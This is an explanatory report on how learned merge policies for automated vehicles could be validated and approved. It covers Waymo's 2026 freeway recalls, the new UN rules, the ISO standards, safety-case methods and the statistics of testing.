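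On 11 November, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. It continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so its freeway programme is back at an earlier stage.

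Waymo's November recall covers 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November, the company had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Waymo says that none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury. This is only mildly reassuring, because even if the incidents were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision would be 24% per incident.

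The 13 incidents in the June recall were probably not independent, since they all happened on three days, seven of them on 18 May. Human drivers vary, but cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same set of cones, so the whole fleet may fail there on the same day. The mileage formula treats each mile as a separate trial, so it overstates the evidence when many cars pass the same places. A thousand safe merges at one ramp provide much less evidence about other ramps than a thousand safe merges at different ramps.

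### Were the fixes too quick?

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated-vehicle safety, blames the way Waymo repairs faults. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* (June 2026), he argues that a quick fix led to further incidents and eventually a recall in three cases, the third of which involved roadworks. According to *Weekly News*, a newsletter on automated-vehicle safety, the other two involved cars that entered flooded roads at speed and cars that passed stopped school buses.

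Wilkins reports that Waymo describes the November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as it expands into more complex driving. Potter reports that the company has also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

The autumn incidents came after Koopman's article and fit the pattern it describes. The evidence is strongest for the update of 6 November, since three cars entered closed lanes within three days. It is weaker for the June software because the recall reports don't give freeway mileage before and after that update, so the incident rate may have fallen even though incidents continued. Besides patching the software, Waymo took its cars off freeways for over a month, starting in May. But it is hard to call a type of failure "isolated" when it appeared in two states and returned after a recall.

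### Fewer injury crashes

Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. At the injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 208 reported injuries over that distance, so an 82% difference is far too large to be chance.

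Any comparison with human drivers also has to adjust for differences in reporting, because people leave many minor crashes unreported, while US rules require companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. Koopman considers Waymo's claims overstated and thinks it will be years before anyone knows the net effect on safety at scale.

The total of 270 million miles is also close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their result would apply only if nobody had died in a crash involving the cars, and if the software and the mix of roads had stayed the same throughout.

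The overall figure does not separate freeways from other roads. The freeway share is probably small, because paying passengers had been able to take freeway trips for only about six months before the May restriction. Suppose freeways made up 10% of the miles, and human drivers had the same injury-crash rate on every type of road. Waymo's cars could then have had 82% fewer injury crashes overall while being no safer than human drivers on freeways, as long as they had 91% fewer on other roads. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the overall figure alone cannot rule it out.

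The closed-lane incidents barely affect these statistics, since a car that drives through roadworks without hitting anything adds miles but no crash. So Waymo can report 82% fewer injury crashes while a regulator calls its freeway driving an imminent hazard. The crash rate measures harm so far, mostly in ordinary driving, while the incidents reveal a behaviour that could kill a road worker, even if it has rarely happened.

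### No merge failures in the recalls

The reported freeway failures involved closed lanes and a police traffic break. Neither the June recall nor the published accounts of the November recall include a failed merge from an on-ramp. The closest report is a passenger's account, in The Washington Times (2026), of a spring incident. The passenger said the car "started freaking out" near a merge where the lanes were "kind of all merging". This is one rider's impression of an incident near roadworks, and it doesn't establish that the car misjudged a gap.

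The absence of merge failures from the recalls is weak evidence that Waymo's cars merge well. Recalls cover only defects that a company or a regulator has identified, and they don't include the number of merges attempted. The incidents also don't show that the prototypes described earlier would fail in the same way, because those are separate systems. Waymo's case does show that a system can go through years of testing, enter service and still meet situations that its validation missed.

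Closed lanes still matter for a merge policy. None of the eleven numbers that Lin, McPhee and Azad's policy receives represents a cone, a sign or a police car. If roadworks have closed the lane beside the ramp, there may be no vehicles in it for hundreds of metres, and the policy would treat it as an ideal gap. It would treat the empty road ahead of a traffic break the same way. A shield that checks only RSS distances would also allow the merge, because no vehicle is nearby. Another part of the ADS would have to recognise the closure and override both the policy and the shield, and even a million test merges onto open lanes would not check whether it does.

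## What must be shown before such a system may be approved?

Regulators approve vehicles and whole automated driving systems, not merge policies, so evidence about merging is one part of a much larger file. In June 2026, governments agreed on two UN instruments that set out what the file should contain. The maker must use evidence to argue that its system is safe enough, but there is no fixed pass mark for a merge.

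### Three routes to the road

The routes to market differ mainly in who checks the evidence and when. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, contrasts the European and US systems. EU countries use type approval, in which an authority tests and approves a vehicle before the maker may sell it. In the United States, makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator can investigate and seek a recall afterwards.

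The third route is permits, which control where and how a company may test or operate its vehicles. An authority can restrict them at short notice, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

### Two instruments and their dates

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted both instruments on 24 June 2026. They have the same technical requirements but different legal effects.

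| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Effect | Authorities grant approvals that other participating countries recognise | Each country decides how to bring the rules into national law |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established on 24 June 2026 |
| Next step | In force from about 30 January 2027, unless too many countries object | National rule-making |

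The UN Regulation is due to start in January 2027, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* instead said the rules were expected to start in about a month. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the Regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of them do.

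The GTR needed no such wait. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, established it by consensus on 24 June, with three abstentions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. But the GTR binds no carmaker until a country adopts it, so the July date is not a compliance deadline under either instrument.

According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the vote means the United States should start a national process to adopt some or all of the GTR, or notify the forum in writing why it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

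### What the maker has to produce

The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) requires a safety management system, tests in several environments, a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service. Much of its wording appears in comments by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, on the January 2026 draft. Negotiators later made mostly editorial changes to the parallel UN Regulation, though GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) also lists changes to fallback and data recording.

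A safety management system is a company's procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. It covers staff training, suppliers and responsibility for safety decisions. For a merge policy, it would determine who may release a retrained network and which tests the network must pass first. Assessors audit the system, but the Alliance points out that the draft did not specify how often.

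The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the automated driving system (ADS) poses no unreasonable risk. It must define the system's operational design domain (ODD) and undergo independent review. The Alliance says the draft left unclear whether reviewers from a separate part of the manufacturer's organisation count as independent, and it wants them to.

Evidence must come from virtual, track and real-world tests. According to draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the coverage of these tests should be judged by operating environment, driving skill, scenario type and traffic rule, and no single measure is enough. Other road users in the tests should show a broad range of real behaviour. Mainline vehicles that all follow the intelligent driver model are unlikely to do so.

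The maker must also show that its simulator is credible for the purpose, which for a merge would include the comparisons with real vehicles described earlier. The January draft even covered the qualifications of individual staff who run the simulation tools, which the Alliance considers far too prescriptive. Staff qualifications are weak evidence that a simulated car brakes like a real one, but an inexperienced team may not notice when the simulated braking is wrong.

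All this guidance is provisional. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum may adopt it in March 2027, about two months after the UN Regulation is due to take effect.

### How an authority checks the claims

An authority can review the documents, audit the company and run its own confirmatory tests. The draft guidance allows these tests to be virtual, and the scenarios may lie inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD. An assessor could therefore test whether a car recognises that cones have closed the lane beside the ramp, even if the maker excludes roadworks from the ODD. In the January draft, though, confirmatory testing was optional for each country.

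An application can continue after a failed test. Under the proposed procedure described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the assessor gives the results to the manufacturer, which runs the same tests. If the manufacturer gets the same results, it develops a remedy. If not, the manufacturer and the assessor discuss the difference and agree on what to do next.

This procedure could miss intermittent faults. Suppose a merge on a test track goes wrong in one run out of five, depending on when the mainline car arrives. If the manufacturer runs the test once, it has an 80% chance of a clean result. Running it 14 times would raise the chance of seeing the fault at least once from 20% to about 96%.

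If the ADS is in a collision during real-world or confirmatory testing, the draft guidance requires a root-cause analysis. If the ADS contributed to the collision, the manufacturer must show before approval how it has dealt with the cause. With a learned policy, engineers may be able to reconstruct what the network received and what it did without being able to explain why training produced that response. Japan raised a similar concern about end-to-end systems in an October 2026 proposal, which lists poor reproducibility and difficult accident analysis among the problems and suggests considering specific requirements for these systems (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

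### Monitoring after approval

After approval, the maker must monitor the vehicles' performance, investigate safety-relevant events and report them. The vehicles must also carry a data recorder. In the January draft, reportable events included injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance objects that going to a pharmacy for a bandage might count as medical attention, and that an automated car can need a tow after only minor sensor damage.

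Near misses could provide earlier warnings. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on US driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Time to collision scored 0.832. Evaluating a merge would also require a measure for the vehicle behind, because a car that merges too close in front of another may have a clear road ahead.

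### As safe as which driver?

The January draft required an ADS to be safe "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than requiring it to match the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If careful drivers have half the injury-crash rate of the drivers Waymo compared its cars with, Waymo's 82% advantage falls to 64%.

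For merging, the benchmark is harder to apply because official statistics don't count attempted merges. Draft guidance posted on GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose a method and explain it. One type of method compares the system with a reference driver, and another sets out how the system is expected to behave. The guidance doesn't treat either as better.

The choice of criterion could decide whether a policy is approved. Suppose careful drivers crash once in a million merges and a policy crashes once in two million, but in 2% of its merges the policy forces the driver behind to brake hard. It would pass a comparison of crash rates but fail a rule against forcing others to brake hard. Two manufacturers using different criteria could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same policy, one judging it safer than a careful driver and the other judging it unfit for release.

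The draft also requires, without exception, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". The Alliance argues that no driving system can guarantee this, because road users can be hidden or unpredictable and vehicles cannot stop instantly. The objection is weaker for crashes that someone else causes, since the rule covers only those the ADS causes. But deciding what the ADS caused raises the same difficulty as deciding blame in RSS. The draft guidance refers collisions after deployment to the monitoring process, taking account of local law.

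### What the rules require of a merge

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* notes that an active ADS performs all the tactical functions of driving. Choosing a gap is a tactical decision, so the GTR's general requirements apply to merging. The car must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, obey traffic rules and avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic.

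*ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) describes proposed UK guidance on disruption, under which using an on-ramp counts as normal interaction even though other road users may have to adapt their speed. A policy therefore does not have to wait for a gap so large that nobody else reacts. This is important in dense traffic, where few gaps meet the RSS distances.

Sidley points out that the draft GTR sets no quantitative performance requirements, so the maker has to choose a limit on how hard a merge can reasonably make other drivers brake, and defend it. Suppose a car merges at 22 m/s and holds its speed, and the mainline driver behind is doing 30 m/s and takes one second to respond. The merge needs a gap of 40 m behind the car if that driver should never have to brake harder than 1 m/s², but only 19 m if the limit is 3 m/s².

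The requirements for fallback are also unsettled. When an ADS cannot continue, it must bring the vehicle to what the rules call a mitigated risk condition. In September 2026, the UK listed open questions about how to define this condition and assess its risk. A merge policy whose only fallback is to stop at the end of the acceleration lane would need a convincing answer to these questions, because stopping there creates its own risks.

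Under another piece of draft guidance, the ADS needs a strategy for detecting and responding to instructions from police officers and other road-safety agents, including those given through lights, sirens, signs or audio messages. The manufacturer may use remote staff for this.

### Regional rules in late 2026

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in Regulation 2022/1426. They cover a safety management system, traffic scenarios, checks on virtual test results and reports on vehicles in use. Slides by DG GROW, the European Commission's industry department, list lane changes and motorway entry and exit among the minimum scenarios. A later amendment adds separate requirements for automated valet parking.

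In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national authorisation scheme. Its safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and a company must be legally responsible for how each vehicle drives. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services earlier.

**China** is writing mandatory national standards that build on the GTR and add more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The standards will cover Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human fallback within their ODD.

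The **United States** has no federal rule requiring a manufacturer to prove that an ADS can merge safely before selling it. Existing standards mostly cover the vehicle and its equipment. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of them apply to new vehicle designs, including those with an ADS. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, roadworks and validation, and is taking comments until July 2027. It has separately asked to renew mandatory incident reporting for three years.

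California requires separate permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. A company that carries paying passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. These permits cover the system's use in California and do not replace federal vehicle standards.

### What the ISO standards contribute

Manufacturers can use international standards to organise much of the evidence. Each covers a different way in which a merge can go wrong.

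**ISO 26262** deals with faults, such as a computer that fails halfway through a lane change. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether people could control it. The ratings determine how strict the development process must be. For the most demanding class, the standard gives a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours, or about 31 billion merges at 11.5 s each. Meeting this target does not prevent the policy from making bad decisions when the hardware is working correctly.

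ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, which include most failures of a learned merge policy. The system may be unable to handle a situation, or a person may misuse it in a foreseeable way. For example, a working radar might detect a fast motorcycle too late for a safe merge. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the known risks and search for unknown ones.

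ISO 34502 describes how to build test scenarios for automated driving on motorways and similar roads. It treats disturbances to perception, traffic and vehicle control separately. For a merge, a tester could start with a mainline car that speeds up, then add a hidden vehicle or a wet road. The standard also distinguishes collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable from those that are not, so that an automated driving system does not fail the test for a crash that no competent driver could have avoided.

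ISO/PAS 8800 extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the data, training, testing and monitoring of AI components in road vehicles. In reinforcement learning, much of the data comes from the simulator, so the developer would need to justify the simulated drivers and the reward as well as the finished network. The document is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full ISO standard.

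BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* covers the whole ADS, with guidance on design, verification, validation and post-deployment work for Level 3 and Level 4 features. None of these standards sets an acceptable collision rate for merging, so a company that followed them all would still have to choose one.

Updates to a network create another gap. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system, a set of audited company procedures for data, training, validation and model changes. Its purpose is to avoid a new approval for every model update. This would make frequent repairs practical, but auditors would have to confirm that the company checks each retrained policy for unintended changes.

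### Audited argument or fixed tests?

The co-chair from Japan told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and suppliers, welcomed the approach as safe and flexible enough for innovation. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, said in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that the common framework gives manufacturers certainty and consumers more confidence.

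There are good technical reasons not to rely on a fixed list of tests alone. No list can contain every merge, and a developer can train a policy on a published list until the policy passes. A short list also misses uncommon faults. If an authority runs 20 independent merge tests, a policy that fails 1% of such merges will pass all 20 about 82% of the time.

The Alliance supports safety cases and urged the United States to vote for the GTR. But it does not think that auditing a company's processes guarantees a minimum level of safety, because the result depends on the people involved and their judgement. It also objects that the draft does not define how many scenarios are "sufficient", and notes that US law requires federal safety standards to be objective and measurable. In the United States, it would prefer documentation reviews and audits rather than approval before deployment.

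The Alliance's alternative is incomplete. It recommends scenario-based metrics but quotes NHTSA's view that the data and methods for automated driving system performance standards "do not yet exist". Until they do, the Alliance would use the absence of unreasonable risk as the standard, which is no easier to measure than the performance of a careful driver.

Other critics worry more about the public than about the cost to manufacturers. In *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, the German trade magazine Autohaus calls the demands on driving ability modest. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU's 2022 rules leave the uncertainty unresolved at approval and extend testing into normal use, which makes the public subjects of a continuing experiment. The alternative is to keep vehicles off the road until their makers resolve the uncertainty, which the mileage calculations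 in the previous section suggest could take decades for rare crashes. Eriksson's criticism is strongest where regulators react slowly to monitoring results.

The 2021 text of UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping (copy on Lexploria), sets a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead for each speed, such as 26.7 m at 60 km/h. An examiner can measure this distance and reach a clear verdict, but the limit itself is debatable, since the RSS formula, with the values used earlier, gives 44 m at the same speed. A later version from UNECE includes specifications for track and public-road tests. For situations without a fixed limit, the regulation also uses the competent and careful driver as its standard.

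For merging, a small set of fixed tests would be a useful minimum alongside the safety case. The tests could include a mainline driver who closes the gap, a slow car ahead on the ramp, and a closed target lane, with limits on how hard the merging vehicle may make others brake. Authorities could run them as confirmatory tests under the present rules. A pass would not show that the policy is safe in other merges, but a repeatable failure would be hard to explain away in the safety case.

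The rules also need improvement. In September 2026, the UK found that some requirements in the UN Regulation had no specific provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions had no matching requirement. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the rules as a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

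### A typical prototype against the UN requirements

The comparison shows how much a company would have to add before using one of the published merge policies in an approved vehicle.

| UN requirement | What a typical merge prototype supplies | What a maker would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Audited safety management system | A research team and a description of its method | Procedures and named responsibilities for the vehicle's whole life |
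| Defined ODD | The simulator's settings, often one ramp layout in good conditions | Limits on ramps, speeds, weather, traffic and roadworks, and a way to detect when the car reaches them |
| Safety of a competent and careful driver | Comparisons with other algorithms, occasionally with a few people in a simulator | A justified human benchmark for merging |
| No collisions caused by the ADS | Simulated collision rates, from none in 1,000 episodes to several per cent | Causes and remedies for collisions in real-world and confirmatory tests |
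| Compliance with traffic rules | Rewards or penalties for a few behaviours | Rules for each area of operation, including priority, closures and police instructions |
| No unreasonable disruption | Sometimes a penalty for making others brake | A limit on the braking imposed on others, tested with realistic drivers |
| Safe fallback | Braking, a shield or nothing | A fallback that works near the end of the lane and allows for traffic behind |
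| Virtual testing | Hundreds or thousands of merges, usually with formula-driven traffic | Evidence of coverage and a credible simulator |
| Track testing | None | Staged merges with a real vehicle |
| Real-world testing | None | Merges in the intended ODD with real sensors and drivers |
| Safety case and independent review | A research paper, sometimes with peer review | A complete argument for the ADS, checked by a qualified reviewer |
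| Monitoring and data recording | None | A recorder, reports to authorities and a process for correcting faults |

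## How can the separate pieces of evidence be joined into one safety argument?

A safety case joins different kinds of evidence by stating what each piece is meant to show and what could undermine it. The new UN rules will require a safety case for a whole automated driving system, and the argument about merging would be one part of it.

### Claims, assumptions and defeaters

Engineers start with a claim about the whole system and split it into narrower sub-claims until a test, a proof or a record can support each one directly. They also write down the assumptions behind each step. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is sound. One small part of a merge safety case might look like this:

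- **Claim:** the shield never allows a merge that leaves the driver behind too little room to brake.
- **Evidence:** a computer-checked proof.
- **Assumption:** that driver starts braking within one second.
- **Defeater:** the driver is looking at a phone.

The engineers could answer this defeater by assuming a longer response time, which rules out more merges. They could also collect evidence that such slow responses are rare, and count those that do occur as remaining risk.

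Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing the argument as a tree. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) explains its symbols, including a diamond for any claim that still lacks support.

### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it prescribes the topics that a safety case must address. Selvaraj points out in a doctoral thesis, *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2022), that it does not prescribe a development process. The third edition, announced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), added trucks. According to the scope text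 on GlobalSpec, the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so a company can meet all of them and still have an incomplete safety case.

AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a template for that part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to automatic braking for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the full process.

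The original method has two limitations for a merge policy. It focuses on networks that learn from a fixed set of examples. It also assumes the safety requirements for the whole vehicle are correct, so someone must decide separately how hard a merge may make other drivers brake.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to policies that generate their own data in a simulator. The adapted version replaces the data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers cannot see while they work. The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones.

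| | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 tests | Independent team's 500 random tests | Independent team's 250 tests starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |

The vehicle passed the random tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to revise the plans. With 250 tests, the shortfall in reaching the goal could be due to chance, but the time spent in unsafe zones rose by half.

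The example also shows that a test can check something different from the written requirement. The requirement limits every mission to 20 time steps in unsafe zones, but the tests compare only the average with that limit. With an average of 15.9, many missions could still exceed 20. The printed formulas for another check swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, because the reported results make sense, but a reviewer of a real safety case would need to catch it.

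### A safety case for a merge policy with a shield

Suppose a company wants to use a learned merge policy with a shield that enforces RSS distances. The top claim of its safety argument is that merging within the ODD adds no unreasonable risk. The ODD covers dry roads, mainline traffic at 25 to 33 m/s and acceleration lanes at least 375 m long, with no roadworks.

| Sub-claim | Evidence that would serve | Weakest link |
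|---|---|---|
| The specification describes a safe merge | Traffic law, crash records and independent review | The choice of how hard other drivers may have to brake |
| The shield meets the specification whatever the policy proposes | A computer-checked proof, and a check that the code matches the proved model | Anything the model leaves out, such as a car behind on the ramp |
| The proof's assumptions hold on real roads | Recorded merges and brake tests from every part of the ODD | Rare behaviour by mainline drivers |
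| Perception errors stay within the shield's margin | Sensor recordings compared with more accurate measurements | Vehicles that the sensors miss altogether |
| The fallback is safe when the car cannot merge | Track tests with traffic behind, and surveys of the shoulder at each ramp | A car stopped at the end of the lane |
| The complete system rarely crashes in simulation | Weighted random tests in a simulator checked against real merges | The assumed frequency of dangerous behaviour |
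| Road tests agree with the predictions | Supervised merges at many different ramps | Too few merges to reveal rare failures |

Selvaraj describes two modelling errors that can make a faulty controller appear safe, neither of which a reader would notice from the proof's conclusion. In the first, the controller never brakes, but the model always moves obstacles out of its way. In the second, the assumptions are so restrictive that no situation ever requires the controller to act. A merge model in which every mainline driver yields would have the first error, and engineers could use it to "prove" that a shield that approves every merge is safe. Selvaraj's thesis gives conditions that rule out both errors.

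A proof can also establish less than the claim it is meant to support. In one of Selvaraj's examples, the proof shows that the car never exceeds a certain speed at or beyond a certain position, but the safety argument depends on the unproven assumption that keeping to this limit prevents a collision.

The ordinary code around a policy needs checking too. Selvaraj and colleagues examined existing lane-change software and found a bug that broke the rule requiring a car to move to the side it has indicated. A shield that checked a move to the left would be of little use if the car then moved right.

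### From a proof to a probability

A proof gives a yes-or-no answer about a model, but the top claim is about risk on the road. Krook and colleagues connect the two by proving that a model of the car and its surroundings meets the requirement, then using other evidence to show how often each real component departs from its model.

Krook and colleagues give the example of a car that must avoid pedestrians and is allowed one impact below 10 km/h every 100,000 hours. On a road where a pedestrian gets in the way once every 1,000 hours, this allows an impact in 1% of encounters. They divide the 1% between sensing, planning and control so that the shares add up to no more than the total. The sum is a valid upper limit on the chance of an impact in an encounter, even if the components tend to fail together.

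The limits are much stricter for severe impacts. Above 40 km/h, the car may have at most one impact per billion hours, which on the same road is one per million encounters. A component that departs from its model could cause an impact at any speed, so the components would have to meet the one-in-a-million limit unless separate evidence shows a limit on the impact speed.

Krook and colleagues do not validate their assumption about how fast pedestrians move, and say that anyone using the argument must check that assumption on the roads where the car will drive. In a merge, the equivalent assumption is about how mainline drivers behave, and they may well violate it more often than the car's own components fail.

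### The 0.1% outside the proof

Suppose a proof rules out a crash in any merge where its assumptions hold, and they hold in 99.9% of merges. Then

P(crash) = P(assumptions fail) × P(crash if they fail)

The first factor is 0.001. The proof gives no information about the second, so by itself it guarantees only a crash rate of at most one per 1,000 merges.

The proof's assumptions fail in one of every 1,000 merges on public roads. To meet a target of one crash per million merges, the car may therefore crash in at most one of every 1,000 merges in which they fail. By the 3/N rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3,000 such merges without a crash. Collecting them on public roads would take three million merges, as many as testing the target without a proof.

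The proof reduces testing only if engineers can deliberately make its assumptions fail, on a track or in simulation. They then need 3,000 tests instead of three million, if the staged failures resemble the real ones in kind and proportion. The proof also makes ordinary traffic recordings more useful, because engineers can count failed assumptions without waiting for crashes. Ten failures in 17,000 recorded merges would give a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate.

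The fallback also needs a share of the permitted risk, because a proof about the vehicles on the mainline does not cover a driver behind the car on the ramp. Suppose the car uses its fallback in 1% of merges and the company gives it half the permitted risk. The fallback may then cause at most one crash in 20,000 uses, and showing this would take 60,000 crash-free tests. The limit for merges with failed assumptions tightens to one crash in 2,000, which takes 6,000 crash-free tests to show.

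The 99.9% is also an average. If 200 ramps are equally busy, the assumptions could fail in 20% of merges at one of them and never at the others. The company should remove that ramp from the ODD instead of relying on the average.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo decides whether a new version of its system is ready. The review has twelve criteria, which also form the main branches of the company's safety case.

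| Criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | The difficulty and consequences of possible attacks |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts started by others, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
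| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Situations with a high potential for injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Tracking of any risk that remains above "very low" |
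| Field safety | Monitoring in service, with the option to suspend it |

The criterion on impeded progress is especially relevant to merging. It sets target rates for improper stops near high-speed routes, delays to other vehicles, and the collisions that such stops might cause. A policy that often stopped at the end of the acceleration lane could do well on collision avoidance and still miss these targets.

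An expert owner reports on each criterion. A committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also decides how quickly to release the new version to the fleet, how many miles the cars may drive and in which cities. A company could use the same approach for merging, starting with a few long ramps in light traffic.

The reviewers combine the twelve results by judgement, with no formula and no criterion that always takes priority. Favarò and colleagues write that one failing indicator seldom determines the release decision, although single events have blocked releases. They publish no numerical targets and state that the criteria are "not intended to be sufficient" on their own.

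According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company repeats this analysis before it releases safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or introduces new vehicles. The software that drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026 had presumably passed such a review. The later recalls do not show which criterion, if any, should have revealed the problem.

### What survives retraining

Engineers who retrain a merge policy do not have to start the safety case again, but they can't keep all of it either.

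| Evidence | After retraining only the policy |
|---|---|
| Specification | Survives |
| Proof about the shield | Survives if it covers every action a policy could propose |
| Proof about the network itself | Must be redone |
| Perception tests | Survive if the sensors, their software and the traffic conditions stay the same |
| Evidence for the assumptions | Needs checking, because the new policy may choose different gaps |
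| Fallback tests | Survive for the manoeuvre, but not for how often and where the car uses it |
| Failure rates from simulation and road tests | Must be redone with the policy and shield together |

Proofs that cover any controller, such as those described earlier, still apply after the controller is retrained. Krook and colleagues point out that engineers can also reuse recorded sensor data when other components change.

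Failure rates are harder to carry over from one version of a driving policy to the next, even if the monitor stays the same. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a driving network in CARLA and tested five successive versions with one lidar-based emergency-braking monitor. In ordinary traffic, the monitor prevented 76% of the second version's crashes but only 57% of the fifth's. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. The fifth version had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent.

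Engineers who assumed that the monitor worked as well with the fifth version as with the second would have underestimated the fifth version's average crash rate by 39%. Terrosi and colleagues used an immature simulated car and don't expect these numbers to apply to real cars. But the result still shows that a better policy can make the whole vehicle less safe.

A proved shield avoids this problem only while its assumptions hold. Suppose a retrained policy tends to merge into smaller gaps, and the assumptions now fail in 0.3% of merges instead of 0.1%. To keep the overall rate at one crash per million merges, the car can crash in only one of every 3,000 merges where the assumptions fail. The earlier 3,000 clean tests are no longer enough, and the company would need 9,000, all with the new policy.

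### Checking the assumptions in service

A safety indicator is a measurement that shows whether part of the safety case still holds while the vehicles are in use. For the merge policy, useful indicators would include the response times of mainline drivers, the braking the car actually achieves, errors in measured gaps and the number of times the car uses its fallback.

Indicators can reveal a problem long before crashes do. If a fleet makes 500,000 merges a week and an assumption fails in 0.1% of them, there will be about 500 failures a week, give or take 22 by chance. A rise to 0.12% would bring the count to about 600, which would stand out within a week. At one crash per million merges, a 20% rise in crashes would take about four years to stand out.

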